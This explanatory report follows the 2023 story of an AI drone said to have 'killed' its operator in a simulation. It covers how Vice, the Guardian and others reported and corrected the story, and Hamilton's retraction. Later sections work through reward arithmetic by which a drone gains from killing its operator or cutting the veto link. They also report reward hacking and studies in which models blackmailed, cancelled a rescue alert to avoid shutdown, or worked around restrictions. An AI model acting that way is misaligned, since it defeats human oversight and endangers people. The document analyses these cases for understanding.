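# How Vice and the Guardian reported, then corrected, the "AI drone killed its operator" story

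## What did Colonel Hamilton say, and how did it become news?

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in London that a drone controlled by artificial intelligence (AI) had "killed" the person supervising it in a simulated test, a trial run in a computer model of the world. Vice's technology site Motherboard, the Guardian and many other outlets ran the story on 1 June. Within about a day the Air Force had denied running any such test, Hamilton had said that he "mis-spoke" and that the test was only a thought experiment, and editors were rewriting their articles. Reuters, in *Simulation of AI drone killing its human operator was hypothetical* (2023), found people still sharing the first version after the clarification.

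### The speaker and the summit

Besides his AI job, Hamilton commanded the 96th Operations Group at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida at the time. He had taken over the group on 26 July 2022, at a ceremony King (2022) photographed in *96th Operations Group change of command*. The group tests bombs and missiles on F-15s, F-16s, A-10s and other aircraft, in work ranging from laboratory trials to open-air flights, according to *Colonel Tucker “Cinco” Hamilton*, a speaker's biography from the conference organiser IDGA. Before that command, he had been a test pilot on the F-35 fighter and had directed the AI research partnership between the Air Force and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, as Eddins writes in *At Altitude* for the Air Force's own magazine.

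The Air Force also tests much of its autonomous flying at Eglin. The War Zone reported in *Air Force Colonel Now Says Drone That Turned On Its Operator* that stealthy XQ-58A Valkyrie drones were used there for AI work, and that Hamilton was involved in Project VENOM, a plan to fit six F-16 fighters with software that can fly them. His job gave people good reason to take him literally when he said that a drone had misbehaved "in simulation".

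Hamilton spoke at the Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit, which the Royal Aeronautical Society, an aerospace professional body dating from 1866, held at its London headquarters on 23 and 24 May. The summit had just under 70 speakers and more than 200 delegates from the armed services, industry, universities and the press. According to the listing *RAeS Future Combat Air and Space Capabilities Summit* (Académie de l'air et de l'espace, 2023), it was meant to help British forces and their NATO allies prepare to fight together against several kinds of threat at once. Hamilton spoke on the second day, if the news site Insider had the date right in a story copied out by the forum user ClearedHot (2023).

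### The anecdote

The public knows about Hamilton's talk through *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*. Tim Robinson and Stephen Bridgewater, the editor in chief and deputy editor of the Royal Aeronautical Society's magazine, published this account on 26 May 2023.

In their telling, the drone's mission was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile (SAM) sites, the ground launchers that shoot down aircraft. The drone would identify a site, and a human operator would give the final "go/no go" before each attack. Its software had learned the task through reinforcement learning, in which a system tries out actions, receives points, or rewards, for some results, and comes to favour whatever earns the most. This drone earned points by destroying SAM sites.

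Hamilton said the operator sometimes told the drone not to destroy a site, which kept it from earning points. In his account, the drone then attacked the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". When the trainers deducted points for killing the operator, the drone attacked the communication tower the operator was using to tell it not to fire.

Hamilton meant this as a warning to the delegates against relying too much on AI, which he called easy to trick and prone to unexpected strategies. He concluded that nobody can discuss AI and autonomy without discussing ethics. He had already called AI "very brittle" in a 2022 interview that The War Zone quotes.

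Hamilton described the simulation as something that had happened. The phrase "one simulated test" is Robinson and Bridgewater's paraphrase, but they also quote Hamilton himself saying "We were training it in simulation" and, a little later, "We trained the system". He uses the first person and the past tense, and nothing in the passage marks the story as hypothetical. A very suspicious reader might have noticed that the second half switches to the present tense ("It starts destroying the communication tower"), as people do when they work through an example aloud, but people also use the present tense to recount real events.

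No recording or transcript of Hamilton's talk seems to be public, so nobody outside the room can check whether he gave some cue that the two editors missed. The Society released a podcast episode on 26 May, but it was Robinson and Bridgewater's own round-up of the two days. Reuters referred its readers to the Society's written summary for Hamilton's remarks, and the quotations in the news coverage come from the same few hundred words.

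Those words filled four paragraphs of a report that takes about half an hour to read. They came nearly nine-tenths of the way through, after the Swedish air force's scattered bases, an army reserve unit's shop-bought drones and the payment terms that small defence suppliers put up with. Robinson and Bridgewater played up the anecdote's resemblance to science fiction, but did not present it as a scandal, or even as news. Their heading was "AI – is Skynet here already?", after the computer network that makes war on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and in a picture caption they asked whether an armed drone could turn on its creators. They called the example "seemingly plucked from a science fiction thriller". Directly after it, "on a similar note", they described an Air Force officer who writes fiction about future wars to help decision-makers think.

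### What "simulation" could mean

Hamilton's listeners and readers could have understood four quite different activities by his story, and they carry very different weight as evidence.

In a live test, engineers fly real hardware, so a mistake can hurt someone. The Air Force ran a live test with AI in control of an XQ-58A on 25 July 2023, two months after the summit, according to Behind the Wings, an aviation museum's podcast.

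In a computer simulation, software steers a modelled drone through a modelled world with no real aircraft, and engineers can repeat the exercise thousands of times at little cost. Behind the Wings describes a real example in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, set AI software against human pilots in a simulator, and the software won easily. Robinson and Bridgewater's own report includes another, well before the Hamilton passage. A games company told the summit about Gamebreaker, a DARPA project in which AI repeatedly plays a professional version of a commercial wargame to find the winning mix of forces. Nobody writes the software's moves in advance in exercises like these, so whatever it does is a finding, and sometimes a surprising one. Other tests are part simulated and part live, and before the clarification The War Zone was asking whether Hamilton's had been "entirely virtual"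 or partly live.

In a tabletop war game, by contrast, people decide every move, including the drone's, so the result is informed opinion about what a machine might do. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, recalled in DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga* that he first thought Hamilton was describing such a game. He called it a BOGGSAT, the military's acronym for a "bunch of guys and gals sitting around a table".

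Hamilton later said he had described a thought experiment, in which someone reasons through a scenario without running any system. Michael Horowitz, who directed the Pentagon's emerging capabilities policy office, told DefenseScoop that such reasoning comes "even before a simulation, let alone a future battlefield".

Shanahan called the BOGGSAT a thought experiment as well, so even insiders do not sharply distinguish war games from thought experiments. Both are much more clearly distinct from computer simulations. If trained software had attacked its operator in a simulation, that would be an observation, and other engineers would want to see the scoring rules and the logs. An attack that a person imagined is instead an argument about how such software might behave, and should be judged on its reasoning.

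Many early posts left out the simulation, as Sandboxx's *How a false story about the Air Force's 'rogue' AI* points out. This omission made the death sound real. Some Twitter users came closer to the truth soon after the story broke, suggesting that the military might use "simulation" to mean a hypothetical scenario with no software, according to a news report that the blog Mesazona (2023) reposted.

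### From a screenshot to the newsrooms

For five days, hardly anyone outside the field noticed the passage. According to Sandboxx, that changed on 31 May, when people began posting screenshots of it on social media with excited captions. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) quotes one tweet that users shared hundreds of times. The tweet retells the anecdote in five short sentences without using the word "simulation". Readers had to open the attached screenshot, which the British fact-checkers traced to the Society's report, to learn that no one had died.

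As people copied the passage, they also lost the distinction between the editors' paraphrase and Hamilton's own words. On 1 June, MetaFilter user They sucked his brains out! (2023) ran the two together as a single quotation in *Wild stuff from this year's Royal Aeronautical Future Combat meeting*, a forum thread that drew 96 comments. Willison (2023), a technology blogger, posted the paraphrase alone that night and later added a note that the story was a thought experiment. The news outlet Defense One also confused the two in *USAF Calls Killer-AI Report ‘Anecdotal’* (2023), which attributed to Hamilton the sentence in which the AI "decided" that the human was interfering with its "higher mission", although in the Society's report that sentence is Robinson and Bridgewater's. The paraphrase is more dramatic than Hamilton's own quoted account, which also uses such language (his system "started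 realising" things) but keeps returning to the points, which are the actual mechanism.

Newsrooms picked up the story on Thursday 1 June. In a fact-check the next day, Channel 4 listed Vice, Insider and Fox News among the outlets that ran it. It said Vice's article appeared on Thursday evening and drew tens of thousands of social media interactions within hours. These reporters were working from the Society's write-up. The military news site Task & Purpose, in *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*, attributed the story to a "dispatch". The version in AllSides' *US military AI drone simulation kills operator* (2023), which carries the Fox headline, repeats the Society's figures for speakers and delegates. Those delegates included members of the press, yet the story reached the wider media only through Twitter. Perhaps it sounded less startling in the room than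 on the page, or perhaps few general reporters go to such events.

Some journalists tried to reach Hamilton. Defense News asked his test wing for an interview that Thursday and was told he was unavailable, according to Navy Times (2023). The War Zone also contacted the wing and was still waiting for an answer when it updated its story on 2 June. The first headlines appeared before the Air Force issued its denial.

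### Why it caught on

The timing was unusually good for such a story, because it gave editors a concrete example, from a serving colonel, to go with abstract warnings about AI. On 30 May, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other AI companies had signed a statement that AI carries a "risk of extinction" and belongs beside pandemics and nuclear war. DroneDJ (2023) opened its article on the drone with that warning, Defense One closed with it, and Navy Times mentioned it by the sixth paragraph. The War Zone cited an open letter about "profound risks to society and humanity" that the non-profit Future of Life Institute had published in March, with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak among the signatories.

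Experts who spoke to DefenseScoop afterwards thought that the public mood about AI was a large part of why the story spread. Paul Scharre, who studies military AI at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, said that a year earlier the remarks might have interested only "a few niche communities". Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought that "high anxiety" about generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, might have amplified the story. These are impressions, and nobody measured the effect. The dates are consistent with them, since the passage went unnoticed from 26 May, the extinction warning appeared on 30 May, and the screenshots began to spread quickly on 31 May. But a striking screenshot from one account with many followers might have spread just as well in a week when AI was less in the news.

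Shanahan said some people already did not trust the US military with AI, and the anecdote "confirmed their worst fears". He had reason to know, having helped create Project Maven, the Pentagon programme that uses AI to pick out objects and people in surveillance footage. Google employees protested against the programme's use of their company's technology.

The story also had a plot familiar to anyone who had seen a *Terminator* film. Task & Purpose ran its article under a line adapted from the first film, about a machine that "can't be reasoned with".

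## How did Vice and the Guardian report the story, and what did they change?

Vice published the story on the evening of Thursday 1 June and had changed it three times by 7:30 the next morning. The Guardian published the same day and later added the Air Force's denial. Both newsrooms had asked for comment and published without an answer.

### Vice's four versions

On 1 June, an anonymous reader posted the start of Vice's first version on the technology forum Slashdot. The headline was "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator In USAF Simulated Test". In the opening sentence, Vice said that the US Air Force had conducted the test and that Hamilton had "revealed" at a conference what happened.

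Both details went further than Vice's source, the Royal Aeronautical Society's write-up. Robinson and Bridgewater had quoted Hamilton saying "we", but had not said who ran the test. Vice inferred that "we" meant the Air Force, which is the most natural reading of an Air Force colonel's words, but the Air Force later denied running the test. The word "revealed" made things worse because it implies that the claim was true. "Said" would have left responsibility for the claim with Hamilton.

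Some readers took the story further still. One Slashdot commenter asked whether the death was simulated too, "or if they really wasted a life on this". Another thought the test had experimentally proved the "paperclip maximizer" right, referring to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a very powerful AI that is told only to make paperclips and removes anyone who gets in its way. Vice's current article makes the same comparison. Hamilton later said his own story was also a thought experiment.

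Vice's editors added three dated update notes at the foot of the article, explaining what they had changed and why. Other people preserved most of the headlines.

| When | Vice's headline | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 June, before 8:37 PM | "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" | First version |
| 1 June, 8:37 PM | "AI-Controlled Drone Goes Rogue, 'Kills' Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test" | Quotation marks around "kills" and "killed", and details stressing that no real person died |
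| 2 June, 12:55 AM | New headline, wording unknown | The Air Force's denial |
| 2 June, 7:30 AM | "USAF Official Says He 'Misspoke' About AI Drone Killing Human Operator in Simulated Test" | Hamilton's statement that he misspoke |

Channel 4 quoted the second headline in its fact-check. The last headline comes from a screenshot that Dillard (2023) took on 6 June for *AI Drone Did NOT Kill Human Operator In Air Force Simulation*, published by the fact-checking site Lead Stories. That headline very probably dates from 7:30 AM on 2 June, when Vice's editors added their last note, less than eleven hours after their first. They gave no time zone, but if they used the time at Vice's New York headquarters, it was 12:30 PM in London.

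The first change addressed only the fear that someone had really died. Vice continued to report for about four more hours that the Air Force had run the test. In the same note, the editors corrected an unrelated error. They had written that a judge used ChatGPT for a court filing, when it was an attorney.

The final version of Vice's article opens with Hamilton's admission and his statement that the Air Force never ran such a test, "in a computer simulation or otherwise". Much of the rest seems to come from an earlier version. It still refers to "instances of AI going rogue", although the article no longer presents the drone as one. The sentence about requests for comment lists Hamilton's test wing and the Air Force's AI Accelerator, followed by the fragment "the Royal". Presumably an editor began deleting the Royal Aeronautical Society's name after the Society replied, and did not finish.

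### What the Air Force and Hamilton said

Insider reporters Charles Davis and Paul Squire obtained the denial by asking the Air Force to confirm the story, according to Sandboxx. Ann Stefanek, an Air Force spokesperson, told them that the Department of the Air Force had run no simulations of this kind and still intended to use AI ethically. She said it appeared that Hamilton's comments "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal".

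Stefanek later gave Vice, The War Zone and Full Fact a fuller version with one more sentence: "This was a hypothetical thought experiment, not a simulation." Air Force Times' *Air Force official’s musings on rogue drone targeting humans go viral* (2023) also includes that sentence and dates the statement to 2 June. The added sentence is clearer than "anecdotal", because anecdotes are usually about things that happened, whereas a "hypothetical thought experiment" rules out a real test. The War Zone first quoted Insider's shorter version and later received the longer one, which suggests that the Air Force settled on its explanation overnight.

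On 2 June the Society, which had hosted Hamilton's talk, added an update to its write-up, based on an exchange between him and its magazine, *Aerospace*. Sandboxx reproduces the update in full. In it, Hamilton admits that he "mis-spoke" in his presentation. According to the update, his story was a "thought experiment" that originated outside the military. It rested on reasoning about what might plausibly happen, and the Air Force had not simulated it.

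"We've never run that experiment," Hamilton told the magazine, adding that the Air Force would not need to do so "to realise that this is a plausible outcome". He said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, "real or simulated". Although the example was hypothetical, he said, it illustrated the "real-world challenges posed by AI-powered capability" and was why the Air Force was committed to developing AI ethically. Dillard notes that Robinson publicised the correction on Twitter the same day.

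Gizmodo's *The Killer AI That Wasn't* describes Hamilton as being on a "retraction tour" of news outlets. He may have issued only one statement. The sentences he gave Fox News, quoted in *Air Force pushes back on claim*, match those in the Society's update word for word, apart from the American spelling.

Stefanek's explanation that Hamilton's words were taken out of context would put the fault on the Society or the press, whereas Hamilton took the blame himself by saying he mis-spoke. The Air Force continued to blame others. In mid-June, a spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the service had clarified Hamilton's statement "immediately after inaccurate reporting occurred". But Hamilton did not dispute any of the quotations in the update.

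### The Guardian's version, as others described it

The following account of the Guardian's coverage is based on other outlets and fact-checkers, not the Guardian's own article, so it lacks the exact headlines and the times of the changes.

The fullest description is in SEE Check's *Did an American AI drone kill the operator?* (2023), an English version of an analysis by the Bosnian fact-checkers Raskrinkavanje. They found that the Guardian's first version, like Vice's, presented the story as a simulation the US military had run. The Guardian also said it had contacted the Society and the Air Force and received no comment. It later added the Air Force's denial to the article.

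Al Arabiya's *US Air Force denies reports of AI-controlled drone simulation that ‘killed’ operator* (2023) helps to date that change. It cites the Guardian as reporting the denial on Friday 2 June, and attributes Stefanek's statement to Insider. Gizmodo cites the Guardian for Hamilton's remark that the Air Force had never run the experiment, so the Guardian also carried his clarification, though nobody records when the paper added it.

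Other outlets also relied on the Guardian's article, more than on any other in the region Raskrinkavanje covers, which includes Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia, according to SEE Check. RTS, Serbia's public broadcaster, published its version on 2 June under a headline stating that an American drone had killed its operator during a simulation. RTS repeated that the Society and the Air Force had not commented, which was true when the Guardian wrote it but soon stopped being true. It also said that Hamilton had said all this "on his blog", but the blog was the Society's.

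### Publishing before the answers came

Vice asked Hamilton's test wing, the AI Accelerator and, it seems, the Society for comment, while the Guardian asked the Society and the Air Force. Both published before receiving a reply, and nobody has reported how much time either allowed for one.

The story was not urgent. Hamilton had given his talk eight days earlier, and the write-up had been online for six. Vice had the denial within hours of publishing and Hamilton's clarification by the next morning, so a newsroom that held the story overnight would have had a different and probably much smaller one. But editors were under pressure to publish because screenshots were already spreading and they could expect a competitor to run the story if they waited.

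Reporters could have phoned people who build such systems while they waited. In the BBC's *US Air Force denies AI drone attacked operator in test*, a reporter describes spending several hours that morning talking to defence and AI experts, "all of whom were very sceptical". One thought Hamilton's story lacked "important context". Steve Wright, a professor of aerospace engineering at the University of the West of England, said engineers guard against this kind of behaviour by adding a second computer, programmed in an older style, that can "pull the plug" on the first. The Air Force's denial was public by then, which may have made scepticism easier. But Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist, told DefenseScoop that his first reaction to Hamilton's remarks was also to ask "what actually happened?"

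The write-up left obvious gaps. Gizmodo later asked what kind of simulation it was and whether the AI belonged to a government programme. The War Zone's reporter wondered why the designers would deduct points for attacking friendly forces when they could rule such attacks out altogether, for example with geofencing, which confines a machine to a set area. A Slashdot commenter pointed out that if the drone needed the operator's "yes" before it could attack, killing the operator should have stopped it from scoring at all. None of these questions proves that the story was false. But Robinson and Bridgewater had reported the talk, and a reporter who reached them might have learned whether Hamilton had said who ran the test and when.

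### Update, correction or retraction?

The technology site Ars Technica wrote that Vice and the Guardian had updated their stories with retractions. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, told DefenseScoop that "a number of retractions" had come out very quickly. Strictly speaking, a publisher retracts an article by withdrawing its central claim, while a correction fixes an error without withdrawing the article.

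Vice's central claim was that the Air Force had run a simulation in which a drone killed its operator. The final article no longer makes that claim, so in substance Vice withdrew it, but its editors never wrote that they had been wrong. They rewrote the article and listed the changes in notes, each labelled "Update". They explained the two changes of 2 June by citing what the Air Force, and then the Society, had told the press. The new opening describes Hamilton as an official "who was quoted saying" that the test took place, without mentioning that Vice was among those quoting him. Hamilton came closer to a retraction than Vice did, and Channel 4 described him as retracting.

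The case for calling the Guardian's change a "retraction" is weaker. SEE Check describes an added denial, which a newspaper can print while standing by its story. Ars Technica's choice of word is the only sign that the Guardian went further.

Insider came closer to a retraction. According to Channel 4, it first ran a headline that a drone "tried to attack its human operator in a US military simulation". The revised article, Business Insider's *Air Force colonel backtracks over his warning* (2023), ends with a note labelled "Correction" and dated 2 June, in which the editors say that the simulation "was hypothetical and didn't actually happen". They state this plainly in their own voice, although they rely on the Air Force's word. They present the correction as a response to "new comments from the Air Force" and do not say that they published too soon.

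Fox News first reported in its headline that a US military drone simulation "kills operator" and then destroys the control tower. Its rewritten article reports that the Air Force disputes Hamilton's claim, but it has no correction note, so a new reader would not learn that Fox had put the claim in its own headline. Halfway down, the article still recounts the drone's attack on its operator in the plain past tense.

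The War Zone left its original text almost untouched, adding a new headline above it and updates around it. The result is muddled, because readers learn from the headline that the colonel now calls the story a thought experiment, then read an opening paragraph in which he "says that a simulated test saw a drone attack" its controllers, and only then reach the explanation. But they can see exactly what the site first reported, whereas Vice's notes only partly show what Vice first reported.

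Other outlets wrote a second article. The Daily Beast's first, *U.S. Air Force’s AI-Controlled Drone Test Goes Wildly Off the Rails*, carried the label "Skynet is coming" and opened by calling the future "a real killer". The site reported Hamilton's reversal separately, in *Air Force Now Claims Its Simulated AI Drone Didn’t Try to Kill*. The car site Jalopnik also published a new post, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, and acknowledged in it that it had been one of the outlets to pick up the remarks.

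### Careless reporting, or a fair quotation?

The harshest criticism came from Lon Harris in dot.LA, a Los Angeles technology newsletter. In *The AI Killer Robots Are Here, According to Lazy Journalists*, he argued that stories about AI bring in so many clicks that "due diligence isn't getting done as thoroughly as it should", and gave Vice's article as the example. Alex Hollings wrote in Sandboxx that news outlets had seen a chance to turn fear of AI into traffic.

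Both judged mainly by the result, and neither offers evidence of what happened inside the newsrooms. "Lazy" is hard to reconcile with Vice's requests for comment. Harris also made much the same mistake as the reporters he criticised. He wrongly told readers that Hamilton had written the Society's blog post, which would mean the colonel had put the claim in writing himself.

The newsrooms have a reasonable defence. They were quoting a named officer on his own field, from an article by the professional body that had invited him to speak, and nothing in that article marked the story as hypothetical. Reporters routinely publish officials' conference remarks without independent proof. Scharre, who was sympathetic to Hamilton's purpose, told DefenseScoop that Hamilton seemed to have made his point "in maybe a way that was not very precise". Gizmodo was harsher, suggesting that Hamilton had either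 badly miscommunicated or was "just plainly making stuff up".

That defence works for the quotations but not the headlines. As far as anyone knows, Hamilton did say that a drone had killed its operator in a simulation, and Vice was entitled to report that he had said it. But Vice's first headline stated the claim as fact. If the headline had attributed the claim to an Air Force colonel, it would still have been true on Friday morning.

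Full Fact shows that a newsroom can publish before it has every answer. It published its fact-check on 2 June without the Air Force's reply, which it added on 5 June. But it attributed each claim to whoever had made it and told readers that it could not verify which simulations the Air Force or its partners had run.

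## Did anything like it happen, and could it?

Almost certainly no such simulated test took place, but the evidence for this is thinner than the number of denials and fact-checks suggests. Two people, the Air Force spokesperson Ann Stefanek and Hamilton himself, have said it didn't happen, and nobody has produced evidence to contradict them. Whether a drone could learn to behave as Hamilton described depends mostly on how its designers award points.

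### How much the denial is worth

Stefanek spoke for Air Force headquarters at the Pentagon. The War Zone wondered how much her office would know about "a relatively obscure test at Eglin", especially one run entirely on computers. That doubt was reasonable because federal auditors had counted more than 685 AI projects across the Defense Department, at least 80 of them in the Air and Space Forces, according to Air Force Times. Stefanek also hedged, saying "it appears" that Hamilton's comments were taken out of context, which sounds as if she had read his published words but not spoken to him.

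Hamilton's own statement answers most of this. The War Zone had only Stefanek's first statement when it raised its doubt, and Hamilton was in a far better position to know, since he commanded the group at Eglin and was the service's chief of AI testing. The Air Force had just contradicted him in public, so he had reason to fall into line whatever the truth was. But the easiest way to do that was to blame missing context, as Stefanek already had. Instead, he said he had misspoken and insisted that the outcome was plausible anyway, which is an odd thing to volunteer if he was trying to hide a real test.

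A simulated test also needs people to build the simulation, set the scoring and read the logs, and Hamilton's "we" implied such a team. None of the reporters and fact-checkers who pursued the story reported finding a team member, a test date or a programme name.

The BBC reported that some social media users thought the experiment, if it took place at all, was probably a "pre-planned scenario", with the drone's moves written in advance. That would explain why Hamilton spoke of a simulation, but not why he said "we trained the system". The Air Force also denied running any such simulation.

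Stefanek could speak only for the Department of the Air Force. Contractors, universities and other countries' militaries also run simulations. One of them may well have trained a simulated drone that attacked its own side, but nothing connects such a test to Hamilton's talk.

### What the fact-checkers could establish

Channel 4 found "no evidence" that the simulation took place and "strong evidence" that it did not, but acknowledged that it had no access to internal documents or to outside checks on every military simulation. Full Fact was more cautious, reasoning that because the source had backtracked, there was no longer any evidence that the incident had happened as first described.

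Tuquero (2023), writing for the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, went further in *U.S. Air Force didn't conduct AI simulation* and rated the claim False. But the rated claim is that an AI-led drone "killed its operator and took out a communication tower", with no mention of a simulation. That claim is false even on Hamilton's original account, in which nobody died. The article also addresses the simulation, relying on Hamilton's retraction and, because Stefanek did not reply to PolitiFact, on what she had told Insider. Dillard, at Lead Stories, also quoted Stefanek from Insider.

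The four fact-checks would all be wrong if Stefanek and Hamilton were both wrong, so they are not four independent confirmations. Channel 4's conclusion still seems the best of them, because readers want to know whether the incident probably happened, and it matters a great deal that the only witness withdrew his account.

### Whose mistake was it?

The Air Force blamed "inaccurate reporting" when DefenseScoop asked about the story, and some of the coverage did go beyond its source. But the main error, the claim that a test had happened, was already in the quotations the Royal Aeronautical Society published.

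Without a recording, nobody can rule out that Hamilton said "suppose" or "imagine" and that Robinson and Bridgewater left it out. In that case, "taken out of context" would be a fair description. The Society's update suggests otherwise, since it places the slip "in his presentation". The Society had an interest in blaming its speaker, but Hamilton does not seem to have objected, though he would have had every reason to if it had misquoted him.

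Most of the responsibility is Hamilton's. The two editors have a smaller share, because they printed an extraordinary result without telling readers who had obtained it or when. The newsrooms also share responsibility, because their headlines presented his claim as fact. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, thought it unfair to treat Hamilton as a "crazy colonel", given his years of work on testing AI responsibly. He wanted the Air Force to put Hamilton in a room with 20 defence reporters. That might have settled what Hamilton had said and where he got it, but when DefenseScoop asked for an interview, the Air Force sent a one-sentence statement.

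### Where the thought experiment came from

Hamilton said that the thought experiment came "from outside the military", without naming anyone, and Full Fact could find no further details. But current and former Pentagon officials soon discussed it as the military's own work. Michael Horowitz, the policy official, called it "an example of DOD taking safety seriously", and Shanahan thought it showed the Air Force working through what might go wrong. Hamilton may have borrowed an outsider's scenario to make a point to a military audience, in which case the Pentagon can take credit only for repeating it.

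The idea may have come from Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer. Tom's Hardware's *US Military Drone AI Simulation Reportedly Turned on Its Human Operator* quotes Hamilton alongside a passage in which Bostrom reasons that such an AI would do better without humans, because they might switch it off. In both stories, a person who can interrupt the task becomes an obstacle to it. But Bostrom's AI has to foresee the interruption, while Hamilton's drone can learn from being interrupted repeatedly in training. The similarity does not show that Hamilton, or whoever invented his scenario, was drawing on Bostrom.

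Hamilton has since retired from the Air Force and hosts The Fighter Pilot Podcast, whose biography of him describes his AI work but doesn't mention the London talk. He may have said more about it elsewhere. Davies's interview with him, *Will AI Replace Fighter Pilots?*, includes a chapter of nearly eight minutes called "Thought Exercise Presentation". If that means the London talk, the title fits the explanation given in 2023. The episode's published description does not say who came up with the scenario.

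### Do the points add up?

The drone in Hamilton's story does whatever earns the most points. Its behavior is therefore not random, although Gizmodo wrote that it "randomly went rogue".

Suppose a simulated drone finds ten SAM sites and scores 10 points for each one it destroys. The operator would veto three of the attacks, but the drone may fire whenever no veto arrives. If it obeys the vetoes, it destroys seven sites and scores 70 points. If it kills the operator at the start, it receives no vetoes, destroys all ten sites and scores 100. Software that learns by trial and error will tend to learn to kill the operator, provided that the simulation allows this and the software tries it often enough to discover the higher score.

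The designers now deduct 50 points for killing the operator. Killing the operator then scores 100 − 50 = 50, which is less than the 70 for obeying. But the drone can still score 100 by cutting the communication link, which also stops the vetoes and carries no deduction. In Hamilton's story, the drone does this by destroying the communication tower.

A penalty works only if it is larger than the points the drone loses to vetoes, here 3 × 10 = 30. With six vetoes, the same 50-point penalty would be too small, because the drone would earn 40 points by obeying and 50 by killing the operator. The designers would have to guess how often the operator will veto a strike and set a separate penalty for every way the drone could block the vetoes.

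The results change completely if a strike scores only after the operator has explicitly said yes:

| What the drone does | Fires unless vetoed, no penalty | Fires unless vetoed, 50-point penalty for killing | Scores only after a yes, same penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys the operator | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Kills the operator first | 100 | 50 | −50 |
| Cuts the link first | 100 | 100 | 0 |

A dead operator cannot approve anything, as a Slashdot commenter had pointed out, and a broken link cannot carry an approval, so obeying is now the best of the three options. Robinson and Bridgewater wrote that the human gave the "final go/no go", which sounds like this arrangement, where a human must approve each attack. On that reading, the story makes sense only if the software could fire without approval and still collect the points. That would be a bad mistake by the designers, but a possible one. Even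 the stricter rule leaves a gap, because a drone that can forge approvals could still earn 30 points from the three refused sites.

The War Zone argued that drones become more effective with more autonomy, so an operator in the loop will increasingly look like a hindrance. That is a reason to think militaries will drift towards the weaker rule. An obvious way to save time is to let the drone fire unless somebody objects, but under that rule the drone benefits from attacking the operator.

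A simulation could also reasonably include a tower that the drone can destroy. Forever Wars' *The Three Laws of Robotics Will Be Violated Like All Other Laws* points out that forces commonly disrupt an enemy's signals before bombing its air defences, and the drone would be using the same tactic against its own side.

In a later interview, Hamilton was more reassuring. AI "has to follow very narrow rules that humans establish", according to the summary by Behind the Wings, and films make it seem scarier than it is. But the drone in the example follows its rules perfectly, and the problem is that those rules reward the wrong thing.

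### What the specialists thought

Paul Scharre, a military AI specialist, drew a similar distinction. He told DefenseScoop that systems trained by reinforcement learning often do surprising things, but rarely because they have "some higher-level understanding" and turn on their controller, and that usually they take an instruction literally or find a loophole in the reward. His example was a program that learned to play Tetris and paused the game just before the last block fell so that it would never lose. He called Hamilton's scenario "a good thought experiment". The Tetris program is evidence that a system can exploit its reward in this way, but it doesn't show that a drone would learn to attack its operator, which takes several more steps than pausing a game.

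Shanahan was more dismissive. "I don't think it could have happened the way it was described," he said, adding that the Pentagon's review process for autonomous weapons, under Directive 3000.09, "would have caught anything like this". In early 2022, Deborah Lee James, a former Air Force secretary, had similarly doubted that the service would let an autonomous system switch targets by itself if people would die as a result, according to Air Force Times. Both were talking about what the Air Force would permit in a real weapon. Hamilton's story was about software in training, which could misbehave in a simulation even if a review later kept the drone out of service.

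One of the first thoughts of Emelia Probasco, the Georgetown researcher, was "this is why we test and why we test in a simulation". In her view, a simulated death would have been a useful result, although none had occurred. She saw the story as an example of the alignment problem, the difficulty of getting an AI system to do what its makers intend without harmful side effects, and was glad that officers like Hamilton worried about it.

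Steve Wright, the aerospace engineer, gave the most practical answer. He told the BBC that aircraft control computers have two jobs, "do the right thing" and "don't do the wrong thing". The old-style backup computer he described does the second job and can shut off the main computer. Such a backup would help with the drone because it does not learn and has no points to gain. For example, it could block every weapon release that lacks a valid approval, so the drone would gain nothing by killing the operator or cutting the link. Judging which attacks were strange would be harder, because an attack on a friendly communication tower may look much like an attack on an enemy one. The main computer would also have to be unable to interfere with the backup.

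### Tests of AI systems since then

More recent tests are relevant to whether Hamilton's scenario is plausible, but not to what happened in 2023. In June 2025 the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a study of 16 language models from several developers. In one experiment, a model handling email at an invented company learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs. In a more extreme version, the executive was trapped in a server room with lethal heat and too little oxygen, and most of the models were willing to cancel the alert that would have brought help. Direct instructions not to do such things made them less common but did not stop them. The models often wrote out their reasons for acting against the executive and were not collecting points,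 so their behavior is closer to the "higher-level understanding" that Scharre had thought rare than to the Tetris program. The researchers had deliberately left the models few other ways to reach their goals, and knew of no such case in real use.

Anthropic later reported milder real incidents, more like the story's attack on the tower than its attack on the operator. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) disclosed that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some of which belonged to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

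## How much of the correction reached readers?

Nobody can calculate what share of the story's readers later learned it was wrong, because none of the newsrooms seems to have published audience figures for either the original or the corrected version. Indirect evidence suggests that the correction also reached many people, but it came hours later, and many copies of the original version remained unchanged.

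Page views would only partly show how many readers the correction reached. Some visitors to Vice's corrected article had never seen the first version, and some readers of the first version learned the truth from the BBC or Twitter without going back to Vice. Measuring the correction's reach would have required a poll, soon afterwards, asking people what they had heard and what they now believed, but no such poll seems to exist.

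The best evidence of the story's early reach is still Channel 4's report that Vice's article drew tens of thousands of social media interactions. Interactions are usually likes, shares and comments, which are a poor guide to the number of readers because one person can leave several and most people who see a post leave none. Channel 4 gave no matching figure for the corrected article, so we can't use interactions to compare the reach of the two versions.

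### Posts that outlived the correction

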